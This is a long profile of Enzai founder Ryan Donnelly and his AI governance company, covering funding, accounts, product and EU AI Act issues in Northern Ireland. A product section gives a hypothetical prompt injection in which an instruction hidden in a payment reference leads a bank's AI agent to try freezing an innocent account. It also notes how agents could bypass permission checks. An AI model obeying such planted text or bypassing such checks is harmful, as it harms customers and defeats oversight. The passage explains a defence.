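# Ryan Donnelly: from corporate law to co-founding Enzai, a Belfast AI governance company

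## From corporate law to founding Enzai: what profiles and interviews say

Ryan Donnelly is a former corporate lawyer who runs Enzai Technologies, a software company with offices in Belfast and London. He founded it in 2021 with Jack Carlisle, a software engineer. The latest evidence of his current role is *Ryan Donnelly*, an undated profile that was online in March 2026 and calls him "CEO & Co-Founder". It was published by InterTradeIreland, a public body that promotes trade between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. *AI Governance and Compliance*, a podcast page from Seedcamp, one of Enzai's investors, gives him the same title.

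AI governance means the rules, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation decides which AI it uses and how, and Enzai makes software for managing them in one place. The platform starts from an inventory of the AI systems the organisation builds or uses, with an owner for each. According to The Irish Times' *Belfast start-up Enzai raises $4m in seed funding round* (2023), customers build up the inventory, apply policies and procedures to it, and then measure compliance. Enzai has since added tools for restricting AI agents, which are AI systems that answer questions and also take actions with software.

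If a bank buys a program that sorts job applications, someone at the bank enters it in the inventory and names a colleague as its owner. The owner answers questions about what the program does and whom it affects, and the answers determine which rules apply. The platform keeps the assessment and the name of whoever approved it, so the bank can show both to a regulator who asks about the program two years later. The quality of the record depends on what people enter.

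### The EU AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is the law mentioned most often in connection with Enzai. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices and leaves most AI systems alone. Apart from the bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III covers sensitive uses, and the European Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the automated examination of visa applications. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

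A company's duties depend on whether it develops the system (a "provider") or uses it (a "deployer"). In the European Commission's example, the provider develops a CV-screening tool and the deployer is a bank that uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, make sure the system logs its activity, and write documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. The provider must also give the deployer clear information, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security.

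Deployers have lighter duties. According to *Article 26*, the European Commission's summary of the relevant part of the Act, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. Employers who use such a system at work must tell the affected staff and their representatives. Deployers must also tell people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

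None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Under the amended text, the duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they start only if the systems' design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

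Enzai will therefore be more than six years old before the first of the high-risk duties binds anyone.

### The legal career

According to InterTradeIreland, Donnelly practised corporate law in London at leading international firms, including Allen & Overy and Akin Gump. Corporate lawyers mostly handle company business such as acquisitions and share sales. InterTradeIreland's one-sentence account is the most specific one of his years in law, but it omits dates, job titles and how long he stayed at either firm.

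The podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, on which Donnelly appeared, introduces him in nearly identical words but leaves out the names of the firms. The similarity suggests that both texts come from a biography that Donnelly or Enzai supplied, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

Two other sources describe Donnelly's legal career differently. *Ryan Donnelly*, a profile by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which supported Enzai in its first years, says he was a lawyer who advised "legal firms worldwide about their technological responsibilities", with a special focus on data protection. "Legal firms" may be a slip, since Donnelly worked at law firms, whose clients are usually other kinds of business. BusinessCloud, a British business news site, went further in its coverage of an Enzai funding round and called him "a leading lawyer in the AI regulation space".

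"Corporate lawyer" is the best supported of these descriptions because it is the only one that comes with named employers, who could confirm or deny it. The data protection work may well be real too, since a corporate lawyer can easily end up advising on personal data, and it would help to explain where the idea for Enzai came from. "Leading" has the least support and reads like the language of a funding announcement. Neither InterTradeIreland nor the Academy mentions a practice in AI regulation, and the EU's main law on the subject entered into force three years after Donnelly started the company.

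The only line on Donnelly's professional admission is in Founder Lodge's *Enzai*, an entry on a start-up listing site, which lists him as "Lawyer (admitted in England and Wales)". The entry is labelled "Certified by Founder", so this is most likely a self-description. It does not specify whether he qualified as a solicitor or a barrister, and it is weaker evidence than an entry in a regulator's register. No reliable source appears to give his university, his degree or the year he qualified.

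Why he left is harder to establish. Matthew Thompson wrote in *The Small Steps To Success w/ Ryan Donnelly*, his notes to an episode of the podcast *Best of Belfast*, that Donnelly had moved in four years from "a career he hated" to a start-up that he enjoys running. NI Connections' *Ryan Donnelly* has the same line, but NI Connections was Thompson's partner for the episode and reprinted his notes, so it is not separate evidence. The wording is Thompson's. He puts quotation marks round another phrase, about "getting smacked in the face" by early difficulties, presumably because Donnelly used it, but not round "hated". This evidence is too weak to attribute that feeling to Donnelly, though it seems fair to infer that the episode dealt with an unhappy period in his earlier career.

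### The missing record and the first product idea

Donnelly and Carlisle started from a problem with documentation. According to the Academy's profile, Donnelly had noticed that organisations building AI products kept no auditable record of their design decisions, the technical specifications, or how people were supposed to use the product. Donnelly expected that they would eventually have to produce verifiable documentation that would stand up to challenge.

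The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone, such as a job applicant, was unfairly disadvantaged. When a system is opaque, the next best evidence is what its makers wrote down at the time about the data they chose, what they tested and what they told customers not to do with it. Without those notes, an outside reviewer has very little to work from, and reconstructing them after the original engineers have left can be nearly impossible.

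Donnelly's background in data protection probably made the gap stand out, though this is an inference, as the Academy's profile does not make the connection explicit. European data protection law already required many organisations to keep written records of how they handled personal data, and in 2021 there was no general equivalent for AI. The profile gives no figures on how many AI developers lacked such records, so the claim rests on what Donnelly had seen in practice. Part of the prediction has since come true, at least in law, because EU legislation includes detailed documentation and activity logs among the duties of providers of high-risk systems.

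The first product idea followed directly from the complaint. The founders planned a tool that would let people building AI record fundamental design decisions as they made them. Its "automation and translation tool" would also gather metadata (information about files and data, such as who created them and when), along with material already in the developer's archives, and turn all of it into readable technical documentation. "Translation" here seems to mean turning raw technical material into ordinary prose.

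The Academy reported Donnelly's view that the market needed a specialised tool, even though companies already had plenty of software for writing documents, because generic documentation tools could not handle the nuances of building AI products. That is plausible, but any founder in his position would have to believe it. When the Academy published the profile, Enzai had not yet made the product generally available and was preparing to launch it with "beta partners", early users who try unfinished software.

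Carlisle's role gets much less coverage. The Academy calls him Donnelly's "software engineer business partner", and BusinessCloud also describes him as a software engineer. This suggests that Donnelly brought the legal problem and Carlisle the ability to build something for it, but neither source says who did what.

### From Ormeau Baths to the first investment

Companies House, the UK's register of companies, lists Enzai Technologies Limited as a private company in Northern Ireland, incorporated on 13 August 2021, whose stated business is software development. This is the only firm date in the company's early history, and it matches the founding year in the press coverage.

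The company worked from Ormeau Baths, a co-working space for young companies in a former Victorian bathing house in the centre of Belfast. An Enzai founder (probably Donnelly, judging by the duties he describes) told Sync NI, a Northern Irish technology news site, that the people who ran Ormeau Baths had recommended applying to the Regional Talent Engines programme. The Royal Academy of Engineering runs the programme, and the founders already knew its Northern Irish team, which was based in the same building.

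The Royal Academy of Engineering describes Regional Talent Engines as a six-month "pre-accelerator" for early-stage founders in Northern England, Northern Ireland and Wales. A pre-accelerator helps people who have an idea and perhaps a prototype reach the point where investors or a more advanced programme might take them on. Donnelly joined in 2022, which Northern Financial Review's *Academy launches Sheffield startup, spinout hub* (2025) gives as the programme's first year.

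Enzai closed its first investment round while on the programme. If Donnelly started in 2022 and stayed for the usual six months, the round closed in 2022 or the first half of 2023. In the Sync NI interview, Donnelly called the Academy team's advice "critical to closing" the round and said the company "wouldn't be where we are today without it". In the Academy's own profile, Donnelly praises the "world-class mentors" who helped to shape the business. This praise deserves some discount, because both texts are in effect testimonials for the programme, and a participant who got little out of it would be unlikely to appear in either. Still, Donnelly ties the help to a concrete event, the closing of the round.

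The same interview has the most useful description of how the founders decided what to build. Donnelly advises newcomers to start with a subject that will interest them for ten years or more, and to form a hypothesis about a problem somebody might have. The quality of this first guess "really doesn't matter at all", because it will probably be wrong. The next step is to take it to potential customers, listen to the problems they identify in their own work, and revise it after each conversation until the problem is clear. Only then should anyone start designing a solution. Enzai's founders had "probably over 200" of these conversations.

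That figure is an estimate from memory, with no breakdown of who the 200 people were or how many later bought anything. Such conversations are a good way to discover that nobody has the problem a product is meant to solve. They are weaker evidence that people will pay, since agreeing with a founder over Zoom doesn't commit anyone to buying. The founder said the approach suited software sold to large businesses and might not carry over to consumer products or hardware.

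The product did change. *Belfast-based startup Enzai Technologies makes keynote speech at Bitkom's Big-Data.AI summit*, an undated Sync NI report, describes Donnelly launching what the company by then called an AI governance platform at a Berlin event run by Germany's digital industry association. Users could assess the risks of their AI systems, compare the systems with emerging international rules, and set up controls. Technical documentation, the centre of the original plan, was now only part of the product. The likely buyer had changed too, since a documentation tool is for the engineers who build an AI product, while a governance platform can also serve a bank or insurer that bought its AI from another company. In the interviews and profiles, neither founder links this change to the 200 conversations, but it is the kind of revision their method should produce.

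## Enzai's funding, size, product and customers: what filings, press reports and the company say

### The 2023 seed round

Enzai has announced one large investment, a seed round (an early sale of shares to investors) that raised $4 million (£3.2 million) on 5 September 2023. Cavalry Ventures, a Berlin investment firm, led the round, and Seedcamp and Techstart Ventures joined. Techstart, a Northern Irish fund, had already invested at the earlier "pre-seed" stage, probably in the round that Donnelly closed while on the Academy's programme. CMS (2023), the law firm that advised Cavalry on the deal, gives the same amount and the same three funds, so Enzai is not the only source for these details. The published accounts of the deal omit the size of the pre-seed round, the company's valuation and each investor's share.

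The Irish Times named four individual backers: Paul Forster, founder of the job site Indeed; Jonathan Kewley, co-head of the technology group at the law firm Clifford Chance; Sam Gill, co-founder of Sylvera; and Alexandre Berriche, founder of Fleet. Kewley is the most interesting, because a technology lawyer at a large firm should have a good idea of what big companies worry about. But a personal investment of unknown size is a fairly weak endorsement.

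According to UKTN's *Belfast-based Enzai raises £3.2m for AI governance software*, the money was for hiring in engineering, operations, policy, sales and marketing. The raise is not evidence that Enzai was selling much at the time, since Cavalry says it invests early, "often pre-product and pre-revenue".

Enzai's website now lists its backers as NAP, Seedcamp and Techstart. NAP is the new name of Cavalry, the lead investor in 2023. Cavalry's old site opens with the words "Cavalry is now NAP" and lists Enzai as an investment.

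No press report of a later round appears to exist as of November 2026. In July 2026, VCBacked, a database of start-up funding, still listed the 2023 round as Enzai's latest. It is a weak source, because its $4 million total leaves out the pre-seed money and it puts Enzai's headquarters in London.

Enzai may also have received a smaller top-up. *Tech SMEs invest over £4 million to increase exports* (2025), a press release from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, reports that Enzai and another Belfast company, Rubik Technologies, received "additional investment" through Techstart II. This fund is part of the finance programme of Invest NI, the region's public development agency. According to the release, the investment brought in almost £2.9 million of private money, but it doesn't give a date or say how the money was split between the two companies. This could be the 2023 round,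 which falls within the three years of support that the release covers, or something newer.

Some rivals have raised far more. Gordon (2026) reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* that Zenity, an Israeli security company that protects businesses against the risks of AI agents, had raised $125 million. That round was about 31 times the size of Enzai's. It took Zenity's total to $185 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding* (2026). Zenity overlaps with only part of what Enzai sells, so JetStream, which works on AI governance for large companies, may be a fairer comparison. JetStream raised $34 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI’s governance gap*. Enzai also publishes comparisons of its product with those of IBM and ServiceNow, which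 can fund a governance product from their other business.

### What the accounts imply about revenue

Enzai does not appear to publish its revenue, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. It files as a micro-entity, a UK company small enough to file very short accounts and keep its profit and loss account off the public register. CorpSignals' *Enzai Technologies Limited*, a page on a commercial site that repackages company data, lists micro-entity accounts made up to 31 August 2025, seven employees and current assets of £2,977,092. Current assets are cash and anything a company expects to turn into cash within about a year, such as unpaid invoices.

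Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company meets the conditions for a micro-entity in a given year if it stays within at least two of three limits. Parliament has since raised the turnover and asset limits. The old ones still apply to financial years that began before 6 April 2025, according to *Is a company micro?* (2018, updated 2025), a helpsheet from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. Enzai's year began in September 2024, so the old limits apply.

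| Test | Limit | Enzai, according to CorpSignals |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £632,000 | Not given |
| Balance sheet total | £316,000 | At least £2,977,092 |
| Average number of employees | 10 | 7 |

The balance sheet total is all of a company's assets before subtracting its debts. Enzai's current assets alone were more than nine times the limit for that total, so it must have qualified on turnover and employees. On the simplest reading, its turnover in the year to August 2025 was no more than £632,000.

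A company loses micro-entity status only after failing the test two years running, which weakens this conclusion. For example, if Enzai had sales of £500,000 in the year to August 2024 and £900,000 in the following year, it would fail the test in 2025 but could still file as a micro-entity, because that would be its first failure. Assuming that assets were above the limit in both years, we can safely conclude only that turnover was no more than £632,000 in at least one of them.

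CorpSignals does not give a year for its figures and warns that they may be inaccurate, so anyone relying on them should check the filing at Companies House. The turnover test for an individual company leaves out sales made through a separate company, such as an American subsidiary if Enzai has one. The employee count covers only people with an employment contract with Enzai Technologies Limited, which excludes freelancers.

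The asset figure is a little puzzling. If it dates from August 2025, Enzai had almost as much in current assets as it had raised two years earlier, even though seven employees at an assumed £50,000 a year each would have cost £700,000 over that time. Customer payments, grants, tax credits, new investment or the undated Techstart II money could have made up the difference, or the figure may come from an earlier year. If it does date from August 2025, the company was in no immediate danger of running out of cash, though current assets don't include what it owed.

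This revenue would be small even for a seed-stage company two years after its round, but the whole market was also small. The research firm Gartner estimated sales of AI governance platforms at $65 million in 2024 and expects them to exceed $1.4 billion by 2030, according to Trustible (2026), a competitor of Enzai. At the exchange rate of the seed round, £632,000 is about $790,000, or a little over 1% of the 2024 market.

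CorpSignals also lists two unnamed directors, and two unnamed individuals who each have a stake of more than 25% and have been on the register for four years. They are very probably Donnelly and Carlisle. If so, the founders together still held more than half of the company after selling shares to at least three funds.

### Offices, hires and partners

In May 2024 Enzai opened an office in New York, its first in North America. In a company statement, *Enzai announces major push into the US with senior hire* (Cluer, 2024), Donnelly described "an incredibly high level of demand" from companies in the US and Canada. Enzai hired Var Shankar as Chief AI and Privacy Officer to lead the office. Shankar had run the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, and had earlier practised law at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York.

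Enzai no longer listed the office under "Where we work" in November 2026, when it named only Belfast and London. Shankar still had the Enzai title in the programme for a December 2024 event by GRC World Forums, a conference organiser. The World Economic Forum's *Var Shankar*, a profile online in 2026, introduces him as a lecturer at Purdue University and chair of the Council on AI Governance, and leaves Enzai out of his past jobs. *Var Shankar*, a profile by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also leaves it out. He probably left Enzai after December 2024. Neither he nor Enzai appears to have announced a departure or explained what happened to the office, and Enzai may still have staff in the US who work from home.

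Donnelly's 2025 comments put more weight on Belfast. In the Department for the Economy's release, he said that Enzai was "born in Belfast" and intended to grow from there, with customers in North America, Europe and Asia. The company, which had a staff of seven, was creating five jobs in business development and customer support. The choice of roles suggests that by late 2025 the founders thought finding customers was more pressing than building software.

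Enzai moved its registered office in December 2025 from the Belfast premises of law firm A&L Goodbody to Create Lab on Bruce Street, the Belfast address on its website. Its London address is Prince Philip House, home of the Royal Academy of Engineering.

A partnership with Kainos, a much larger Belfast technology company, gave Enzai another way to reach customers. Donnelly (2024) said in *Kainos and Enzai announce key strategic partnership on responsible AI governance* that Kainos would offer Enzai's platform to its own clients. The arrangement makes sense for a small company, since big organisations are often reluctant to buy from a supplier they have never heard of. The announcement has no sales target, and there is no public figure for how many Kainos clients took up the offer.

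### How the product grew

By 2023, Enzai had replaced the documentation tool its founders first planned with a register of AI systems with policies attached. *Enzai: AI Model Inventory*, a case study the company wrote for a UK government catalogue, describes a central database to which a business could upload its models by hand or through a software connection, "whether they have half a dozen or a thousand". That year's new feature, Controls, let legal, technical and business staff assess a system together. The 2024 Kainos announcement also listed automated assessments and dashboards for managers.

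By late 2026 Enzai's product had four main functions: finding and listing AI systems, reviewing requests for new ones, assessing each system against laws and standards, and blocking forbidden actions by AI agents. Suppose a bank is considering a fraud-detection model from an outside supplier, and one of its analysts is already using a trial version without telling anyone.

The inventory is supposed to catch this. Enzai's *AI discovery and inventory* describes a tool that finds the AI employees already use, so their employer can assign each system an owner. Enzai says the tool can do this without naming the employees. Older versions relied much more on people registering the AI they were using, which the analyst in this example had not done.

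The analyst then makes a formal request by giving Enzai's intake tool the supplier's documents or a few lines of description. Enzai's AI agent drafts the answers to the form, and the analyst checks them. The request goes to the people at the bank who can approve it, and the platform records their decision. Each customer decides which requests get a lighter review, so a bank can use a shorter checklist for a note-taking tool than for a model that affects lending. Drafting by AI should save time, but a busy analyst may accept a wrong answer, and the record could then look complete while being false.

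The next step is the assessment, for which Enzai's main frameworks are the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets it. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency. The EU AI Act's high-risk category for AI that judges people's creditworthiness excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so the bank's model is probably exempt from the high-risk duties.

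That could change if the bank's lending team began using the fraud scores to turn down loans. The software would be the same, but the bank would now be using it to judge creditworthiness. Enzai warns that such a new use can make the customer the tool's legal "provider", which brings heavier duties. An inventory that listed only the software's name would not show this change, so it has to record each use separately.

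The platform can also monitor a system after approval. *Enzai AI Governance Platform*, an entry the company wrote for the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools, describes automatic alerts when a system's performance, accuracy or fairness falls outside a set range. If the fraud model began to flag far more innocent customers than usual, the responsible staff would get an alert. The alerts are useful only if someone has chosen a sensible range and connected the right data.

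The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties makes buying less urgent. In the meantime, Enzai can sell to companies that follow voluntary standards or American rules. Its website covers a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 and guidance for US banks on managing their models. That guidance has excluded generative AI and AI agents since April 2026, and Enzai offers banks advice on governing both.

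### Blocking an agent

The agent controls differ most from the 2023 product because they can stop something from happening. The other functions mostly help people make and record decisions.

Suppose the same bank has an AI agent that investigates suspicious payments. The bank has approved it to read transactions and write case notes, but not to freeze accounts. A fraudster hides an instruction in a payment's reference line, and the agent reads it and tries to freeze an innocent customer's account. According to Enzai's *AI agent governance*, the platform checks each attempt to use a tool (a "tool call") before it runs. It would block this one because the account-freezing tool is not in the agent's approved group. The agent can then request access and give a reason, and a person approves or rejects the request. The platform logs the attempt, the request and the decision.

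This design is sensible because it doesn't depend on the agent recognising that it has been tricked. But the agent could still misuse an approved tool. If the bank had approved the agent to freeze accounts, a check on tool permissions alone would not stop it from freezing an account wrongly. The person who reviews access requests also has to be sceptical, since the agent may give a persuasive reason for a bad request.

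How firmly Enzai can enforce the rules seems to depend on where the agent runs. On a customer's own servers, the customer has to block direct outbound traffic so that the agent's calls go through Enzai, or the agent could bypass the check. For Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, Enzai says it discovers the agents that employees have made. For Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for businesses, it says it imports records of sessions and the tools used in them. These functions help with oversight but don't by themselves stop a call. Other agents can check their approvals with Enzai through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to tools, but this works only if the agent makes the check.

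Customers also have to choose what the software does if it loses its connection to Enzai while enforcing controls. By default it blocks AI traffic until it reconnects, which is safer but would halt the bank's fraud investigations. It can instead keep applying the last rules it received. Enzai does not see prompts unless the customer chooses to share them.

All of these descriptions come from the company, and no independent test of the product appears to be public. Enzai claims that its product cuts the time it takes to review new uses of AI by 80%, but it has not published a method for that figure. It also claims "over 1.3M" decisions, risks and controls tracked. It's hard to learn much from that total because it combines three different things, and a single assessment could generate dozens of them. Enzai has held ISO/IEC 27001 certification since 2023, with yearly audits by the certification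 company NQA. The certification is meaningful outside evidence about how Enzai manages information security, but the standard does not cover whether the governance product works.

### Customers and the Gartner mention

Enzai describes its market as "regulated enterprises", meaning large organisations in regulated fields such as banking. According to its entry in the OECD catalogue, its customers include Fortune 500 companies and organisations in sectors from healthcare to entertainment. The OECD states that it does not vet or endorse entries, and the page's section for user experiences is empty.

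None of the press reports, government releases or catalogue entries about Enzai names a customer. Enzai's home page has a heading for "Select customers", and an earlier product page quotes a user who called AI governance "critical for us". Many companies prefer not to disclose their compliance software, so the shortage of names is not damning. But Trustible, a competitor, lists Leidos, Guardian Life and Molson Coors among its customers, so some large buyers evidently don't mind being named.

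The Fortune 500 claim is compatible with the accounts. Enzai's prices do not appear to be public, but at an assumed £50,000 a year, twelve customers would bring in £600,000, just under the micro-entity limit, and a handful of them could easily be very large companies. The accounts are harder to reconcile with a long list of big customers paying for full use of the platform, unless another company books the sales or most of the growth came after August 2025.

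Enzai also advertises an "Honorable Mention" in Gartner's 2026 *Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms*, Gartner's first on AI governance. A Magic Quadrant is a chart that ranks suppliers on their ability to deliver and the strength of their plans, and many corporate buyers use it to draw up a shortlist. Only 13 companies met the requirements for inclusion, according to *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader*, an announcement by Monitaur, one of the 13.

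Gartner gives an Honorable Mention to a company it considers worth knowing about but does not place on the chart. Trustible also received one, and the Gartner text reproduced in its announcement is a short factual description of the product, without a score. Enzai's mention is therefore decent evidence that Gartner's analysts know of the company and consider it a real participant in a market that, by Trustible's count, has more than 100 suppliers. The mention does not rank Enzai against those suppliers, and Gartner states in its standard disclaimer that it does not endorse the companies in its reports.

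## Donnelly's published views on AI risk and regulation, checked against later events

Donnelly has talked about AI governance in public since Enzai's early days. He gave the keynote at Bitkom's summit in Berlin, was invited to 10 Downing Street in 2023, and appeared on Seedcamp's podcast in July 2024. Enzai also has a podcast. Podcast show notes are usually someone else's summary, so his views are clearest in two written texts, a 2023 interview about AI risk and a 2025 article about Northern Ireland. Both contain claims specific enough to check against later events.

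### The 2023 interview on AI risk

The Royal Academy of Engineering interviewed Donnelly before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted in November 2023. The summit concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Donnelly called frontier AI "a bit of a nebulous term" and thought the government might miss other risks by focusing on it. He said that kinds of AI that had existed for more than five years, some for more than ten, were already "doing real damage in the world".

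His example was the software banks use to detect fraud in customers' transactions. When banks rush it into production, he said, it starts "randomly shutting down" personal and business accounts and locks people's money away. He thought this was avoidable because many techniques for managing the risk already existed. He wanted the summit to produce a clear plan for today's risks. He also wanted it to discuss getting organisations to adopt quality management systems, which are procedures for checking that they build and use tools properly. He accepted that this was less "headline grabbing" than other topics but thought it would do more good.

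Donnelly named no bank and gave no figures, so the interview can't establish how common wrongful freezes were. Later evidence supports his broader point. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The workers' case is close to Donnelly's example because in both an automated system wrongly puts someone under suspicion.

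The EU AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover fraud detection, so a bank that checked only its high-risk systems could miss the harm Donnelly described.

This does not settle how much attention frontier AI deserves, because governments can work on both kinds of risk and Donnelly did not try to compare their size. He also said generative AI had been "around in labs for years" and had only recently become commercially viable. He argued that the rush to make money from it gave an impression of great speed, "but in reality it is not" moving that fast. This view of the pace of progress makes it easier to give frontier AI lower priority.

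He was right that the technology was older than it looked, but an old technique can still improve quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, by the time a skilled person would need. It found that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour by March 2025.

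That trend includes autumn 2023, when Donnelly spoke, so his remark was hard to defend even then, at least for software. Rapid progress also weakens the case for putting frontier AI second, because ordinary organisations soon have to manage systems that were at the frontier a year or two earlier.

Donnelly thought people had a reasonable grasp of direct risks, such as image generators producing illegal or inappropriate pictures. He worried more about indirect risks, and asked what would happen if people used these models for everything, AI-generated content filled the internet, and developers trained new models on it. "We have no handle on those kinds of risks", he said. He was raising questions more than making predictions, so there is little to check against later events. On direct risks, the human rights committee lists sexualised deepfake images of women and girls among the harms it heard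 about. People had foreseen that risk and it still caused harm, which suggests that understanding a risk is often easier than preventing the harm.

Donnelly proposed organisational policy as the remedy. Employers already use policies to influence how staff behave, and he argued that they could direct the use of AI in the same way. They would also have to measure compliance, which he said was getting easier "with technologies like ours". Enzai sells the remedy, so he had an interest in recommending it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and he may well have started the company because he believed it.

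In the bank example, the remedy would plausibly help, because the bank could require every anti-fraud system to pass a test on past transactions before launch, then count how many innocent customers the system blocked each week. Policy is less useful when the fault lies inside a model that the organisation bought and cannot inspect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that those organisations are often badly placed to spot the risks. Donnelly wanted tools "built and deployed in the right way" and did not oppose duties on developers, but most of his practical advice was for organisations that use AI, which are Enzai's typical customers.

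Donnelly thought the UK could lead the world in AI regulation because of its legal tradition and access to talent. That has not happened so far. In September 2026, the human rights committee called the UK's legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates the regulators. Donnelly thought Northern Ireland was "even better placed" than the rest of the UK because it has access to both the UK and EU markets. He wrote about its position between two legal systems in his 2025 article.

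### How a new EU law reaches Northern Ireland

On 24 March 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU AI Act should apply in Northern Ireland. Donnelly explained the proposal that month in *European Commission advances view that AI Act applies in Northern Ireland*, on Enzai's website.

When Brexit took the UK out of the EU's single market, negotiators wanted to avoid checks on the land border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, which many people feared would lead to violence. The compromise kept Northern Ireland largely inside the single market for goods but outside it for services, capital and people. Checks take place at ports between Northern Ireland and Great Britain instead. Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework, the current version of this arrangement, lists the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland.

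When the EU amends or replaces a law on that list, the new version normally applies automatically. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can try to stop it with a procedure called the Stormont Brake. This takes 30 members from at least two parties, according to *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a report by the Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee. The new version must also differ significantly from the old one and have a significant, lasting impact specific to everyday life in Northern Ireland.

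The AI Act was a new law with no earlier version in Annex 2, so it could be added only if the UK and the EU both agreed in the Joint Committee, which oversees the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

Donnelly explained this accurately but left out one safeguard. UK ministers normally need the Northern Ireland Assembly to pass an "applicability motion" with support from both unionists and nationalists before they agree to add a new law. Donnelly stressed that the Stormont Brake does not cover new laws, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the Assembly has no say over them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) says ministers can agree without a motion in exceptional circumstances, or if they judge that the law creates no new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK. The Assembly's *Brexit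 and Beyond* reported that the government cited the second exception in early 2026 for adding a law on mobile machinery that occasionally uses public roads.

Donnelly also pointed out that parts of the AI Act could take effect in Northern Ireland without any such agreement. Articles 103 to 107 and 109 of the Act amended older product laws that already applied there, including one on two- and three-wheeled vehicles. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* lists the same articles as replacement law. The articles require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules about AI used as a safety component.

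By March 2025 the Commission had written no such rules. Donnelly concluded that none of the Act's operative provisions were in force in Northern Ireland, but that they could later take effect there indirectly. He added that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which did apply there, separately covers some aspects of AI.

### Goods, services and the firms affected

Because the Windsor Framework mainly covers goods, the Commission proposed to apply the Act only to products and to services connected with placing products on the market. Donnelly doubted that this would make the law clearer, since the Act does not draw a sharp line between goods and services.

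Suppose a factory in Belfast buys a machine with a safety camera. The camera is part of a good, but the AI that interprets its pictures may run in a distant data centre, under a subscription, with monthly updates from the manufacturer. Someone would have to decide whether that subscription is part of the product, a service connected with it, or a separate service that the Act would not cover in Northern Ireland. The UK government also seems to have found the issue difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) called the Act "complex" and said its interaction with the Windsor Framework needed "further dialogue and consideration".

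Donnelly thought the answer might hardly matter for most businesses because of the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies outside the EU to follow its rules so they can sell there. He argued that any Northern Irish business working with AI probably had customers in Europe and would therefore already be complying.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, put more weight on the burden for local firms. In Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, he warned that the proposal could put an AI company in Belfast "at a disadvantage to one operating in Brighton", and he expected it to widen the regulatory gap between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK. But in the same interview he called the proposal "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" commercially, because firms selling AI products into the EU had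 to comply anyway.

Rory Campbell, a partner at the law firm Lewis Silkin in Belfast, also expected minimal impact on companies that planned to sell AI systems in the EU. He was concerned about businesses that buy an AI system for their own staff or customers and may not expect it to bring EU duties. Lewis Silkin (2025) advised such firms to check the system's risk category and whether their contract with its provider protects them. Campbell also thought local firms might have to follow two diverging sets of rules once the UK passed its own AI laws.

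The three lawyers agree about exporters but disagree about firms with only local business. Donnelly's assumption that nearly everyone working with AI has European customers is believable for software developers, but much less so for a Belfast recruitment agency that uses AI to sort applicants for local jobs. Campbell's warning fits that agency better, although the limit to goods might exclude its software.

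Donnelly's message that businesses must comply with EU law regardless suits Enzai, which sells compliance software. But he also played down the effect of the proposal, whereas a company that only wanted to alarm customers would have exaggerated it.

Official evidence supports Donnelly for one industry, machinery. In a letter to the Assembly committee, the Cabinet Office (2026) wrote that businesses supplying machinery in Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK mostly deal with the EU, and that it expected them to meet EU requirements on AI as part of their normal practice. Manufacturers also need the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, and would probably struggle to get it from outside assessors if they ignored the AI requirements. This is decent evidence about machine makers, but it doesn't apply to firms like the recruitment agency.

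### The route through machinery law

An indirect route of the kind Donnelly described opened in July 2026 through the EU's Machinery Regulation, a product law his article had not mentioned. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, also amended this regulation. The regulation replaces a law listed in Annex 2 and starts to apply in Northern Ireland on 20 January 2027.

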